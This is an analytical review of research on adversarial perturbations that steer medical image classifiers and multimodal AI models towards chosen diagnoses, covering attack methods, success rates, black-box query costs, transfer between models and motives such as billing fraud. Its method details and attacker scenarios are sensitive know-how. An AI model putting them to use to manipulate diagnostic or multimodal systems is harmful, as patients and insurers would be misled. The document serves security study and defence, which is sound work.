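A success rate covers all test images together, but a patient with melanoma wants to know how many melanomas the classifier would miss. The success rate sets a lower limit on that number. Suppose that the success rate is s and that the class of interest makes up a share q of the test images. A share 1 − s of all images escaped the target class. In the worst case for the attacker, every one of them came from the class of interest, so the pattern moved at least

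1 − (1 − s) / q

of that class into the target class.

With balanced classes, this limit is tight. When the attack on the Inception V3 chest classifier targeted "normal", the classifier gave that label to all but 21 of the 540 images, a success rate of 96.1%. Even if all 21 showed pneumonia, the classifier labelled at least 249 of the 270 pneumonia images "normal" (92%).

The same reasoning gives a much weaker result for moles (naevi). Naevi make up two thirds of the skin test set, so a classifier can label most images "naevus" without making many mistakes. The 93.3% success rate on Inception V3 means that 202 of the 3,015 images were not labelled "naevus". Those 202 could all have been melanomas, so as few as 133 of the 335 melanomas in the test set, or 40%, might have received the label. On VGG16, where the success rate was 89.6%, the minimum is 6%.

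The real figure comes from the confusion matrix, a table that shows how the classifier labelled the images of each true class. Hirano and colleagues (2021) give these matrices for Inception V3.

| Error on Inception V3 | Minimum implied by the success rate | Actual share in the confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia labelled normal | 92% | 92% |
| Normal chest labelled pneumonia | 87% | 87% |
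| Melanoma labelled naevus | 40% | 77% |
| Naevus labelled melanoma | 92% | 94% |
| Neovascularisation labelled normal | 36% | 69% |
| Normal retina labelled neovascularisation | 84% | 96% |

Targeted perturbations can force either diagnosis on the great majority of chest X-rays. Without an attack, the classifier made about 13 errors on the 540 images, so its sensitivity and specificity were both at least 95%. The pattern aimed at "normal" reduced sensitivity to 8%, and the pattern aimed at "pneumonia" reduced specificity to 13%.

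The attack hid some diseases better than others. Among the retinal scans, the classifier labelled 86% of those with drusen "normal", compared with 80% of those with diabetic swelling and 69% of those with neovascularisation, which the researchers considered the most serious diagnosis. Among the skin lesions, more serious diagnoses weren't consistently harder to hide. The pattern caused the classifier to label 86% of basal cell carcinomas, a skin cancer, "naevus", compared with 85% of benign keratoses and 77% of melanomas.

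Non-targeted patterns can also cause false negatives, but the attacker has less control over the result. At 4% size, a non-targeted pattern made Inception V3 miss 86% of melanomas, but it labelled 41% of them as a class of early and pre-cancerous growths, which would still cause concern. The non-targeted chest pattern made the same network label 80% of normal chests "pneumonia" and 84% of pneumonias "normal", a near-reversal that no targeted pattern can produce. An attacker could not rely on this effect, because similar patterns made the two VGG networks assign nearly all images to a single class.

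### The six weak results

Of the six low success rates, two are for melanoma, on VGG16 and VGG19, and four are for normal retinas, on both VGG networks and both DenseNets.

The retinal results are worse for the attacker than they look. Once corrected for the 25% baseline, the success rate on VGG16 shows that the pattern moved only a small share of the diseased scans:

(0.324 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 10%.

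For the other three networks, the figure is about 22%. The true figures would be higher only if the pattern had also pushed some normal scans out of the "normal" class, which did not happen on Inception V3. The melanoma pattern for VGG16 had a similar success rate but moved a larger share, at least 33% of the other skin lesions, because few of the images were melanomas at the start.

Hirano and colleagues point out that the VGG networks were relatively robust and that shallower networks tend to resist attacks better. That fits the melanoma results, but it doesn't explain why two much deeper DenseNets also resisted the pattern for normal retinas, or why the VGG networks were as vulnerable as the others on chest X-rays.

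The success rate also depends on the norm used to limit the pattern. With both limits set to the same percentage, the melanoma pattern for Inception V3 succeeded about 95% of the time under the L2 limit but only about 75% under the L-infinity limit, even though the L-infinity limit allows a stronger pattern overall.

At least some of the failures disappear when the attacker is allowed to change the images more. Minagi and colleagues attacked Inception V3, ResNet50 and VGG16 again with perturbation sizes of 4% for skin and chest images and 8% for retinal scans. With patterns computed on medical images, every success rate was between 97.1% and 99.9%. On VGG16, the rate rose from 40.4% to 97.6% when the target was melanoma, and from 32.4% to 98.6% when it was a normal retina. The rates for naevus now meant that each of the three classifiers missed most melanomas, with minimums ranging from 81%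 to 93%.

For skin lesions, the size limit had only doubled, although changes to the procedure's settings may also have helped. The comparison for retinal scans is less fair. The 8% limit applied to the L-infinity norm and let each pixel change by about 20 brightness steps, so the pattern could be nearly seven times as large as the earlier one in the L2 norm. The VGG16 retinal classifier was therefore vulnerable, but showing this required a much looser limit. Minagi and colleagues did not repeat the test on VGG19 or the DenseNets.

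### COVID-Net at 1% and 2%

The COVID-Net experiment shows even more clearly how much an attack's success depends on the size of the perturbation. Hirano and colleagues attacked the small and large versions of the classifier, which correctly classified about 92.6% and 94.4% of the test images. The test set had only 231 X-rays: 100 normal, 100 showing other kinds of pneumonia and 31 showing COVID-19. The researchers made perturbations targeting each of the three classes, at sizes of 1% and 2%. Under the L-infinity norm, these sizes let each pixel change by at most about 2.4 and 4.7 brightness steps.

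The table gives success rates on the test images in per cent, again with the rates for random patterns in brackets.

| Target class and norm | Small, 1% | Small, 2% | Large, 1% | Large, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, L2 | 78.4 (46.3) | 97.8 (39.0) | 71.4 (44.2) | 98.3 (34.6) |
| Normal, L-infinity | 64.9 (45.9) | 96.1 (39.4) | 56.7 (44.2) | 93.9 (35.9) |
| Pneumonia, L2 | 71.4 (41.6) | 98.7 (35.9) | 66.2 (39.0) | 98.7 (32.9) |
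| Pneumonia, L-infinity | 61.9 (41.6) | 98.3 (37.7) | 53.2 (40.3) | 98.3 (33.8) |
| COVID-19, L2 | 74.0 (12.1) | 99.1 (25.1) | 95.2 (16.9) | 100 (32.5) |
| COVID-19, L-infinity | 84.0 (12.6) | 100 (22.9) | 92.2 (15.6) | 100 (30.3) |

With patterns of 2%, the attacker had nearly total control over both versions, whichever class was the target. When 1% L-infinity patterns targeted "normal" or "pneumonia", the small version still recognised almost all the COVID-19 images, although about half of the images in the other non-target class switched. A 1% pattern targeting "COVID-19" moved about 80% of both the normal and the pneumonia images to that class. An attacker limited to 1% could therefore have produced many false cases of COVID-19 but hidden hardly any real ones. At 2%, almost all the COVID-19 images switched to the chosen class too. The large version showed similar tendencies.

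About 13% of the test images showed COVID-19, but with random noise of 2% size under L2, the large version classified 32.5% of all test images as COVID-19. At least 44 of the 200 patients without COVID-19 would therefore have received a false positive from random noise alone. Noise already pushed this classifier toward COVID-19, and the attack exploited that.

A different mix of images can also make a pattern look less effective on new patients. The 1% L-infinity pattern aimed at "normal" had a success rate of 79.5% on the training images of the small version but only 64.9% on the test images. However, 59% of the training images were normal to begin with, compared with 43% of the test images. If the classifier still labeled every normal image "normal" and never gave that label to a COVID-19 image, the pattern turned 52% of the pneumonia images "normal" in training and 50% in the test, so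 it worked about equally well on both.

The experiment included only 31 COVID-19 images, which limits what we can conclude about missed cases. On the large version, the 93.9% success rate for "normal" guarantees by itself only that at least 17 of the 31 switched. Even if all 31 had switched, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 89% to 100%.

### Is "ill" easier to force than "healthy"?

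One might expect false negatives to be harder to force than false positives. A pattern can add something that resembles disease to a healthy image, but to make a diseased image look healthy, it has to outweigh the disease already visible.

The retinal results fit this idea best. Patterns aimed at neovascularisation moved at least 84% of the other scans into that class on all seven networks. Patterns aimed at "normal" moved about 80% on three networks and between 10% and 22% on the other four. Class imbalance can't explain this difference, because the retinal training set had equal numbers of all four classes. The skin results on Inception V3 also fit the idea, as the attack made the network label 94% of naevi as melanomas but only 77% of melanomas as naevi.

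But on the chest X-rays in the 2021 study, the success rate was higher for "normal" than for "pneumonia" on all seven networks. The differences were small, between 3 and 24 of the 540 images, and the networks also leaned slightly towards "normal" with random patterns. Still, nothing here suggests that pneumonia was the easier target. The skin results on VGG16 follow the same pattern. At least 69% of the other lesions moved into "naevus", but melanoma was one of the targets that failed.

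On both versions of COVID-Net and under both norms, patterns of 1% size aimed at ordinary pneumonia did slightly worse than those aimed at "normal". If illness in general were easier to force, pneumonia should have been the easier target. The ease of forcing "COVID-19" therefore seems to come from something particular to that class, perhaps its rarity in the training data or the extra weight it received.

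Minagi and colleagues also found evidence against the idea when they computed patterns on everyday photographs instead of medical images, still with full access to the networks. On chest X-rays, these patterns had success rates of 94% to 100% for "normal" but only 60% to 80% for "pneumonia". On VGG16, they reached about 87% for naevus and about 10% for melanoma, hardly better than random noise. On ResNet50, they almost always forced "normal" on retinal scans, but they forced neovascularisation only 36% of the time with one photograph collection and 48% with the other.

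These gaps may come more from the procedure than from the diseases. The chest classifiers labelled about 80% of the everyday photographs "pneumonia" before any attack. The procedure skips images that are already in the target class, so it rarely updated the pattern when the target was pneumonia. Minagi and colleagues apply the same explanation to normal retinas, but their success rates there were all above 92%, so it can't fully account for the gaps.

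Neither false positives nor false negatives are consistently easier to force. Which is easier depends on the classifier, the diagnosis and the images used to compute the pattern. The difference shrinks as patterns get larger. With patterns of 4% and 8% computed on medical images, success rates were all above 97% for both.

### Older networks and small test sets

All these results come from small public datasets. The test images came from the same collections as the images used to compute the patterns, so the results don't show whether a pattern would work as well on scans from another hospital or machine. The chest test set in the 2021 study was also artificially balanced, whereas the full collection had almost three times as many pneumonia X-rays as normal ones.

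The three-task study reduced every image to 299 by 299 pixels, whereas a full-size digital X-ray usually has several million pixels. The reduction itself is plausible, since classifiers commonly shrink their inputs. But an attacker who altered the full-size X-ray would need a pattern that still worked after shrinking, and neither study tested that.

The networks were convolutional designs in common use around 2020, and they had no defence against the attack. The researchers also used each pattern against the network they had computed it for; in the 2021 study, targeted patterns did no better than the baseline on other designs. But the experiments make the threat look smaller than it is, because newer methods of computing universal patterns are stronger than the one used here.

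Nobody appears to have published a white-box test of targeted universal perturbations on a current diagnostic classifier in 2025 or 2026. *When Background Matters* (2026) includes universal patterns aimed at a chosen output, but only as a comparison for its own attack, and against models that describe medical images in words rather than choosing from a fixed list of diagnoses.

The closest recent evidence is a non-targeted attack on tissue images by Wang and colleagues. They computed one pattern for UNI2-h, a large vision transformer whose output feeds a simple classifier for nine types of tissue. The pattern could change each colour value by up to 20 brightness steps, several times more than the 2% patterns of the earlier studies. It cut accuracy from 97.4% to 12.3%, about what guessing would achieve, and the wrong answers fell into several classes.

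Wang and colleagues also computed a separate pattern for each type of tissue to make the classifier fail on that type. On new images, accuracy for the attacked type fell to 29.8%. A pattern made for tumour tissue might therefore hide many tumours, but the attacker would need to know which images showed tumours and could not choose what the classifier reported instead. A targeted version of the attack may well work on such models, since their features are clearly vulnerable to a single pattern, but this has not been tested.

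## How much must an outsider know about the classifier?

An outsider who wants to choose the diagnosis currently needs either a copy of the classifier's weights or millions of its output scores. An outsider with neither can compute a pattern on a different model and hope it transfers to the target classifier. Transferred patterns have badly disrupted some medical models, but nobody seems to have used one to push most patients' images towards a chosen diagnosis.

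### Who has the weights?

The highest success rates so far came from attackers who had the classifier's weights and thousands of images like its training images. An outsider could realistically have both for research models such as the openly published COVID-Net.

Hospitals still have reason to share models after the pandemic, because a single hospital rarely has enough images to train an accurate classifier and privacy makes it hard to pool them. Minagi and colleagues point out that hospitals can share the model instead of patient images, which gives every partner a copy of the weights.

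In 2021, Hirano and colleagues called it unrealistic to assume that medical networks will stay closed, partly because developers intend them for everyday clinical use. But a hospital can run a commercial network without seeing its weights. They argue more convincingly that secrecy would slow down a field that depends on collaboration.

Many medical classifiers also start from public weights. The developer takes a network trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, replaces its last layer, and continues training it on medical images. This is called transfer learning, and is unrelated to the transfer of perturbations between models. An outsider who knows which public network the developer used already has a rough version of the final weights. Minagi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might estimate the rest, but they did not test this.

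### Weights but no medical images

If an attacker has the weights, keeping patients' images secret offers little protection. Minagi and colleagues expected this because earlier research had found that medical training changes a pretrained network surprisingly little, especially a large one. Such a network should still respond to photographs much as it responds to X-rays, so an attacker might be able to compute the pattern from photographs instead.

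They tested the idea on three of the networks from the 2021 study. For each target, they ran the usual image-by-image procedure on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, converting them to greyscale when the classifier expected greyscale scans. They then repeated the attack with Open Images, which had not been used in the networks' training.

Testing three networks with six target classes and two photograph collections gave 36 success rates, 24 of them above 92%. The two collections gave rates within 5 percentage points of each other in all but one case, so any large set of photographs would probably work.

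The weak results came mostly from attempts to force a disease diagnosis. Even the success rates of 60% to 80% for "pneumonia" overstate the effect, because the patterns moved only about 27% to 63% of the other X-rays into that class.

To test whether transfer learning was the cause, Minagi and colleagues trained three new Inception V3 classifiers from random weights, with six times as many passes through the training images as the pretrained ones. The new classifiers were about as accurate as the pretrained ones on retinal scans and chest X-rays, but accuracy on skin lesions fell from 87.7% to 79.2%.

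The new classifiers were harder to attack with photographs on two of the three tasks. Non-targeted patterns made from ImageNet photographs changed 50% of the answers on skin images and 22% on chest X-rays, whereas similar patterns of half the size had changed about 80% and 50% of the pretrained classifiers' answers. On retinal scans, patterns made from photographs worked as well as those made from real scans, and both changed about 75% of the answers. These patterns were fairly large, changing each pixel by up to 40 brightness steps, but random patterns of that size changed only 10% of the answers.

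Transfer learning therefore seems to explain part of the weakness. Minagi and colleagues did not try targeted patterns on the new classifiers, so how much transfer learning matters for steering is unknown. Training from random weights did little against an attacker who had medical images, since patterns made from such images still changed 93% of the answers on skin lesions.

### Nothing but the scores

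Without the weights, an attacker can't compute the classifier's gradients. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, used trial and error instead. Their method needs only a set of images and the scores the classifier returns for them.

The search starts with an empty pattern. At each step, the program picks a random wave of light and dark bands and adds a little of it to the pattern. It then adds the new pattern to every image and queries the classifier. If ρ is the old pattern, ρ′ the new one and p(y | x) the score for the target class y on image x, the program keeps the change when

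the sum of p(y | x + ρ′) over all images > the sum of p(y | x + ρ) over all images.

If the total has not risen, the program subtracts the wave instead. If that fails too, it discards the wave and picks another. As in the white-box procedure, it trims any pattern that exceeds the size limit. The program uses only waves that change gradually across the image, because earlier research on image-specific attacks found such changes more efficient than altering single pixels.

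Koga and Takemoto attacked the same three networks as Minagi and colleagues, with the same limits on pattern size, so their results can be compared to see how much different kinds of access help an attacker. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent for Inception V3, ResNet50 and VGG16, in that order. The first two columns of results come from Minagi and colleagues and the last from Koga and Takemoto.

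| Target class (approximate baseline) | Weights and medical images | Weights and ImageNet photographs | Scores and medical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (10) | 97.1 / 97.7 / 97.6 | 97.1 / 96.0 / 10.5 | 60.9 / 81.2 / 79.0 |
| Neovascularisation (25) | 99.3 / 99.7 / 99.9 | 99.2 / 35.5 / 98.3 | 92.2 / 93.5 / 97.9 |
| Pneumonia (50) | 97.8 / 99.1 / 99.8 | 60.0 / 75.3 / 72.3 | 91.8 / 97.6 / 97.1 |
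| Naevus (65) | 97.9 / 99.2 / 98.7 | 98.8 / 96.2 / 86.6 | 63.8 / 76.0 / 80.0 |
| Normal retina (25) | 98.2 / 99.4 / 98.6 | 98.2 / 99.7 / 92.3 | 27.3 / 28.6 / 25.1 |
| Normal chest (50) | 99.3 / 99.3 / 99.6 | 97.6 / 100 / 95.7 | 67.1 / 53.8 / 97.4 |

An outsider who saw only the classifier's output scores could force disease classes, with success rates from 61% to 98%. Forcing the healthy or harmless class mostly failed. Five of the nine attempts did no better than random patterns, and three moved only about 28% of images from other classes into the target class. The exception was the attempt to force "normal" on the VGG16 chest classifier, which made it label nearly all the pneumonia images as normal.

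Koga and Takemoto offer two explanations for the failures. Trial and error gives the program less information than gradients do, and the target class may already be so common, as with naevi, that an attack can add little. The second explanation can't apply to the retinal scans, where all three attacks failed even though normal retinas were no more common than neovascularisation. Limited information is a more plausible cause there, since patterns computed with gradients succeeded on the same three classifiers.

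The last two columns also show that medical images can help an attacker more than the weights do. An attacker with skin images and only the scores forced "melanoma" on 79% of images, while one with the VGG16 weights and only photographs could not force it at all.

The attacker doesn't need the classifier's own training images. Koga and Takemoto built their patterns from 1,000 skin images, 800 retinal scans and 200 chest X-rays taken from the test sets, and measured success on the remaining test images. For non-targeted attacks on skin lesions, they also tried smaller sets. With 500 images, the patterns changed more than 60% of the answers on all three networks, and with 100, they changed more than half on two of them. Minagi and colleagues suggest that everyday photographs might also work for this kind of search. If so, the attacker would need neither medical images nor the classifier's weights,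 but neither team tested this combination.

### The price of guessing

The search is expensive in queries. Koga and Takemoto allowed 5,000 steps, and each step takes up to two trials on every image in the set. For the 200 chest X-rays, that comes to at most

5,000 × 2 × 200 = 2 million queries.

The maximum is 8 million queries for the 800 retinal scans and 10 million for the 1,000 skin images. At one query per second, 2 million queries would take 23 days and 10 million nearly four months.

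Koga and Takemoto argue that the number of queries hardly matters, because the attacker searches once and can then use the pattern on every patient. This does mean few queries per patient, but the attacker still has to complete the search. An online service could limit the number of queries per user, or notice that someone was submitting the same 200 X-rays up to 10,000 times each with only slight changes.

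Such limits don't help if the attacker has a private copy of the software. Someone who could run the classifier on their own computer at 100 images per second would finish 2 million queries in under six hours, without reading any of its weights. The black-box attack is therefore much more practical against a product that customers install than against one the vendor runs on its own servers.

Hiding the confidence scores would also block this method, since the program has nothing to compare if the classifier returns only "pneumonia" or "normal". But doctors may want the scores, and Koga and Takemoto chose to study classifiers that reveal them because they help people decide whether to trust an answer. Other researchers have built image-specific attacks that need only the predicted class, and Koga and Takemoto leave open whether someone could extend these to universal patterns.

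### Patterns from someone else's model

An attacker who can't query the classifier has to rely on transfer, using patterns computed on another model. In the 2021 study, Hirano and colleagues took targeted patterns computed on Inception V3 and tried them on the other six designs. Success rates fell to the baselines for all three kinds of image.

Their non-targeted patterns did slightly better, changing on average about 45% of the answers on skin images, 10% on chest X-rays and 2% on retinal scans. Hirano and colleagues suspect that transfer needs colour images and many classes, because universal patterns had transferred between ImageNet networks in earlier work. The results fit this explanation, since only the skin images were in colour and they also had the most classes, but three tasks are too few to separate the two factors.

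How well a pattern transfers to other networks may also depend on the method used to make it. In their 2025 comparison on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues computed non-targeted patterns on each of five convolutional networks and tried them on the other four. Patterns from the 2016 procedure changed 22% to 65% of the answers, and patterns from the newest method changed 39% to 96%. The highest rates were between VGG16 and VGG19, which have nearly the same design. Patterns made on vision transformers also transferred to convolutional networks, where the newest method changed about 40% to 55% of the answers on average.

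The 2021 medical study used a procedure close to the 2016 one, so its failures don't prove that medical patterns can't transfer. In 2025, researchers found a medical case in which such patterns did transfer.

### One pattern against seven pathology models

*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier version of the tissue study mentioned above. It describes an attack on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other developers build on. These models turn an image into features, the numbers that they pass to a small classifier. Wang, Yang and colleagues looked for one pattern that would change these features as much as possible when added to an image.

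This approach requires very little knowledge. The attacker doesn't need the correct diagnosis or access to the small classifier that a hospital or company has added to the foundation model. Wang and colleagues downloaded UNI2-h, one of seven public foundation models in the study, and computed a pattern on 900 small images of colorectal tissue. The computation took about 13 minutes on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Using 100,000 images instead brought no significant improvement.

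They then tested the pattern on new images with the other six models, whose weights they had not used to compute it. Accuracy fell from 97.23% to 25.52% on Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% on Prov-GigaPath. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The pattern also reduced accuracy by about 20% on another collection of images, showing six types of tumour from different organs.

Set side by side, the two findings on transfer look contradictory, but the experiments had little in common.

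| | Hirano and colleagues, 2021 | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Skin lesions, retinal scans, chest X-rays | Small sections of tissue |
| Models | Seven convolutional networks of several designs | Seven vision transformers |
| Attacker's aim | One chosen diagnosis | Any error |
| Pattern size | About 3 brightness steps per pixel value, if spread evenly | Up to 20 steps per colour value |
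| Effect on other models | No better than the baseline | Large loss of accuracy |

Similarities among the seven models may be the main reason for the 2025 result. Wang and colleagues believe that the models, although trained separately, represent tissue in much the same way. The models also divide images similarly. A vision transformer first cuts each image into small squares, and the models in this study typically used squares 14 pixels wide. The pattern often looked like a grid that lined up with these squares, so some of its effect may depend on that shared layout. Wang and colleagues expect the method to work on convolutional networks with minor changes, but they have not tested this.

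Attackers can also prepare for models they know nothing about. Wang and colleagues computed a pattern on several foundation models in turn. This pattern damaged the models they had left out more evenly, but it did less damage to each model they had included.

None of this gave them control over the diagnosis. The altered images produced different mixtures of wrong answers on different models. Steering probably transfers less easily than disruption. A pattern can cause an error by pushing the features away from where they belong in any of many directions, but to cause a chosen error it has to push them into one particular region, which may lie in a different direction in each model.

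Wang and colleagues tested seven models, all of them public, on naming the tissue in small image sections rather than diagnosing a patient from a whole slide. They conclude that even proprietary diagnostic systems are open to such attacks. A safer conclusion is that a commercial product built on one of these public models could inherit its weakness, even if the company keeps what it adds secret.

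*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), which compared seven attack methods on seven medical imaging models, also supports the idea that transfer depends on the type of model. When attackers could not see the model, their attacks succeeded 91% to 93% of the time against vision transformers, but only 76% to 79% of the time against convolutional networks. Raising the limit on pattern size sixteenfold changed the success rate against convolutional networks by only 3.5 percentage points, so the choice of stand-in model may matter more than the strength of the perturbation. But these averages don't show that a single pattern could steer the models towards one diagnosis.

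### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models answer written questions about images in words. Some are general products such as GPT-5, and others have had extra medical training. Because companies often keep these models closed, attackers usually compute their perturbations on public image encoders, which turn images into features much as the pathology models do.

The MedFocusLeak attack from *When Background Matters* is designed to be targeted, but it is not universal because each scan needs its own perturbation. The attacker first has a language model write a plausible but false finding for the image. A program then alters the background of the scan, away from the organ or lesion, to draw the attacked model's attention there and make it output something like the false finding.

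The attack transferred to all six models in the study, but not equally well. Another language model rated how much each new answer differed from the original diagnosis. On chest X-rays, the average rating was 0.71 to 0.80 out of 1 for two open general-purpose models and one medical model, but only 0.38 to 0.46 for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a medical model trained to reason step by step. Any plausible wrong diagnosis can score highly, so the rating doesn't measure how often the attacker got the one they wanted.

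*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) includes a smaller demonstration on GPT-4.1, which had to classify a chest X-ray as normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia or lung opacity. A transferred perturbation made the model give a different diagnosis with high confidence. This error is serious for the patient, but it is not evidence that one pattern would work on every patient or that the attacker could choose the diagnosis.

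A universal, targeted and transferable attack exists for everyday images. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a group of public encoders to compute one pattern per target. The attacker supplies a target picture, such as one of a cat, and the pattern pushes the features of any other image towards those of the target. On images not used to make the pattern, their method beat the best earlier universal attack by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0.

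Success rates for universal attacks on these models need careful reading, because an attack can change an answer without producing the one the attacker wanted. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) measured these two outcomes separately on four open models, using everyday images. The perturbations changed 66.4% of 6,615 replies, but only 50 replies (0.76%) contained anything related to the attacker's message, and two contained the exact words. The perturbations changed nearly all replies from three of the models and none from the fourth, BLIP-2.

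Liu and Lao were trying to plant specific phrases such as web addresses, which is harder than making a model pick the wrong diagnosis from a short list, so their result may understate the risk in medicine. The success of Lu and colleagues could overstate it, since a general encoder separates a cat from a street far more clearly than a healthy lung from one with early pneumonia.

Nobody seems to have published an attack on medical models that is universal, targeted and transferable at once. The obvious experiment would be to use Lu and colleagues' method with an X-ray of a diseased lung as the target picture, and count how many healthy patients then receive that diagnosis.

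## Who would want to steer diagnoses, and could they alter the images?

Insiders who profit from a medical classifier's answers, such as doctors paid for each procedure, have the clearest reason to steer it. Many of them take or submit the images themselves, so they could alter them without breaking into a hospital's systems. Criminals, competitors and hostile states would first have to get into those systems, and once inside they would usually have easier ways to make money or do damage. As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of anyone using a universal pattern against a medical classifier outside research.

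### Who gains from a wrong diagnosis?

In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, published in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) warned of such attacks. Finlayson and three co-authors had already given detailed examples in a 2018 preprint, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They were thinking of fraud rather than murder. "There's way more effective ways to kill a person," Finlayson says in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019).

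In the United States, what a doctor or hospital earns from a patient often depends on the diagnosis they record. Some "upcode", or record a diagnosis or procedure that pays more than the true one. The preprint cites an estimate that medical fraud of all kinds cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Insurers often demand test results as proof before they pay, and the preprint predicts that they will also demand a classifier's confirmation. Anyone who could change the classifier's answer unnoticed could then affect whether the insurer pays.

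The simplest example is a dermatologist paid for each operation. One in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. To stop such fraud, an insurer might have a classifier check every skin photograph before paying. A dishonest dermatologist could then add a pattern to the photographs that makes the classifier return "melanoma". If they altered only photographs of borderline moles, on which experts disagree, a reviewer who looked at the photographs later could prove very little.

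Insurers have the opposite interest. If an insurer had to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirmed diabetic eye disease, it could save money by altering mildly positive images until the classifier labeled them negative. This makes sense only if someone else runs the classifier, since an insurer that ran it could raise the threshold instead.

Drug and device makers have more at stake in a single decision. The preprint cites median revenue of up to $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) increasingly accepts measurements from medical images as evidence that a treatment works. If a classifier made those measurements, a company could alter the scans to make tumours seem to shrink.

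A drug company would have difficulty using a universal pattern to make its drug look effective in a placebo-controlled trial. Adding the pattern to every follow-up scan would make both groups look better and leave little difference between them. To alter only the treated patients' scans, the company would need to know who had received the drug, which blinded trials are designed to conceal. The scheme would work better in a trial with no comparison group.

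All these schemes depend on a classifier's output deciding a payment or an approval. In 2018 this was still a prediction, although the FDA had just approved the first image-based system that could make a diagnosis without a clinician.

Replying to the *Science* article in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) argues that adversarial examples closely resemble the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes. This is a fair point about billing codes, where a doctor might bend the rules for a patient whose treatment an algorithm wrongly refused. It is less convincing for universal patterns, which push every patient's result the same way, whether or not the original answer was wrong.

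### What outsiders might want

In *CT-GAN*, a study of tampering with lung scans, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) consider a wider range of attackers. A state could add a tumour to a political candidate's scan so that the candidate withdraws. A criminal could alter a few scans and demand payment for revealing which ones. The paper also lists terrorism, murder, sabotage of a competitor's research, and insurance fraud, which needs no outsider because patients could add an injury to their own scans.

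| Who | Position | Aim | Error they would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor or clinic paid per procedure | Insider | Payment for unnecessary treatment | False positives |
| Insurer | Insider | Fewer treatments to pay for | False negatives |
| Patient with an insurance claim | Insider for their own scan | A payout | A false positive |
| Company testing its own product | Insider | Approval | Mostly false negatives after treatment |
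| Competitor | Outsider | A failed trial | Mostly false positives after treatment |
| Extortionist | Outsider | A ransom | Either |
| State or terrorist group | Outsider | A leader's resignation, public fear or deaths | Either |

Several of these plots target one person, where a universal pattern has no advantage over an image-specific one. A faint pattern of either kind would probably fail against a politician anyway, because doctors would look at the scan themselves and see no tumour. Universal patterns suit attackers who benefit from altering many images, such as a clinic that wants as many moles as possible classified as suspicious, or a saboteur who wants to make a whole hospital's results worthless.

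### From the scanner to the classifier

A computer attached to the scanner turns the measurements into an image and sends the file to the hospital's image archive, known as a PACS (picture archiving and communication system). The archive sends copies to radiologists' screens, to other departments and to the classifier, if the hospital uses one. A separate system handles scan orders and written reports. Some images also arrive from other clinics, over a network or on a disc.

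Someone could alter an image while it is stored or moving between these machines. An attacker who controlled the archive could reach every scan, while one who controlled some other points, such as a single viewing computer, could reach only a few. There are no fewer weak points now than in 2019. In Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), specialists who helped write new American security guidelines for radiology name risks at nearly every stage, from the order for a scan to the finished report.

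Where the pattern is added also determines who receives the altered image. A change made at the scanner or in the archive reaches both the radiologist and the classifier, but if the change is made between the archive and the classifier, the radiologist still sees the original. The pattern then hardly needs to be faint, since nobody normally looks at the classifier's copy.

Insiders often need none of this access. A dermatologist who photographs a mole can alter the file before sending it to an insurer. The 2018 preprint suggests that an eye doctor could fix a printed adversarial patch to the camera lens, so that the camera would record the patch as part of the image. The researchers tested such patches only by adding them to digital images, so it is unclear how well one would work on a real lens.

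The insider's main difficulty is computing the pattern, which requires the classifier's weights, a great many of its scores, or a pattern computed on another model that happens to work on this one. An outsider must also gain access. But the two groups overlap, because outsiders can recruit or bribe staff. Mirsky and colleagues cite a 2018 report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on healthcare to internal threats.

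### A test in a working hospital

Mirsky and colleagues showed that tampering is feasible. With the hospital's permission, they intercepted and altered CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) on the network of a working radiology department. They used a medical dummy in place of a patient and reported the weaknesses to the hospital and its software supplier. The supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told them that hospitals did not commonly encrypt this internal traffic. We can't tell from one hospital in 2019 how many are vulnerable now, but the supplier's answer suggests that this one was not unusual then.

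The researchers also tested whether altered scans would deceive doctors. They trained neural networks to add tumours to lung scans or remove them, filling in the surrounding tissue to match. Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had added tumours and declared healthy 94% of those whose tumours had been erased from the scans, although the second figure works out at 90% from the paper's table of individual readings. The changes also fooled a prize-winning lung cancer screening model almost every time.

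The radiologists then read 20 more scans, this time knowing about the attack. They still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours (9 of 15 readings) and 87% of those with removed ones (13 of 15). The warning seems to have helped more with added tumours than with removed ones, but with only five scans of each kind, the test was too small to show by how much.

Making the fakes look real took some effort. When the researchers used a program to paste ready-made tumours into ten scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fakes, but also called three of ten real cancers fake.

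The CT-GAN hospital test shows that someone could also get a universal pattern into the images, because adding a faint pattern requires the same access as adding a tumour. The radiologists' mistakes don't show that a universal pattern would mislead doctors. CT-GAN changes the anatomy that a doctor sees, whereas a universal pattern leaves the anatomy unchanged and is meant to mislead only the classifier.

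### What a universal pattern saves

Hirano and colleagues consider universal patterns a more realistic threat than image-specific ones because they take fewer resources to use. The tampering software needs only the stored pattern, not a copy of the classifier or a similar model. For the greyscale images in the 2021 study, the pattern is 89,401 numbers, whereas the network that CT-GAN uses to draw tumours has 162.6 million weights.

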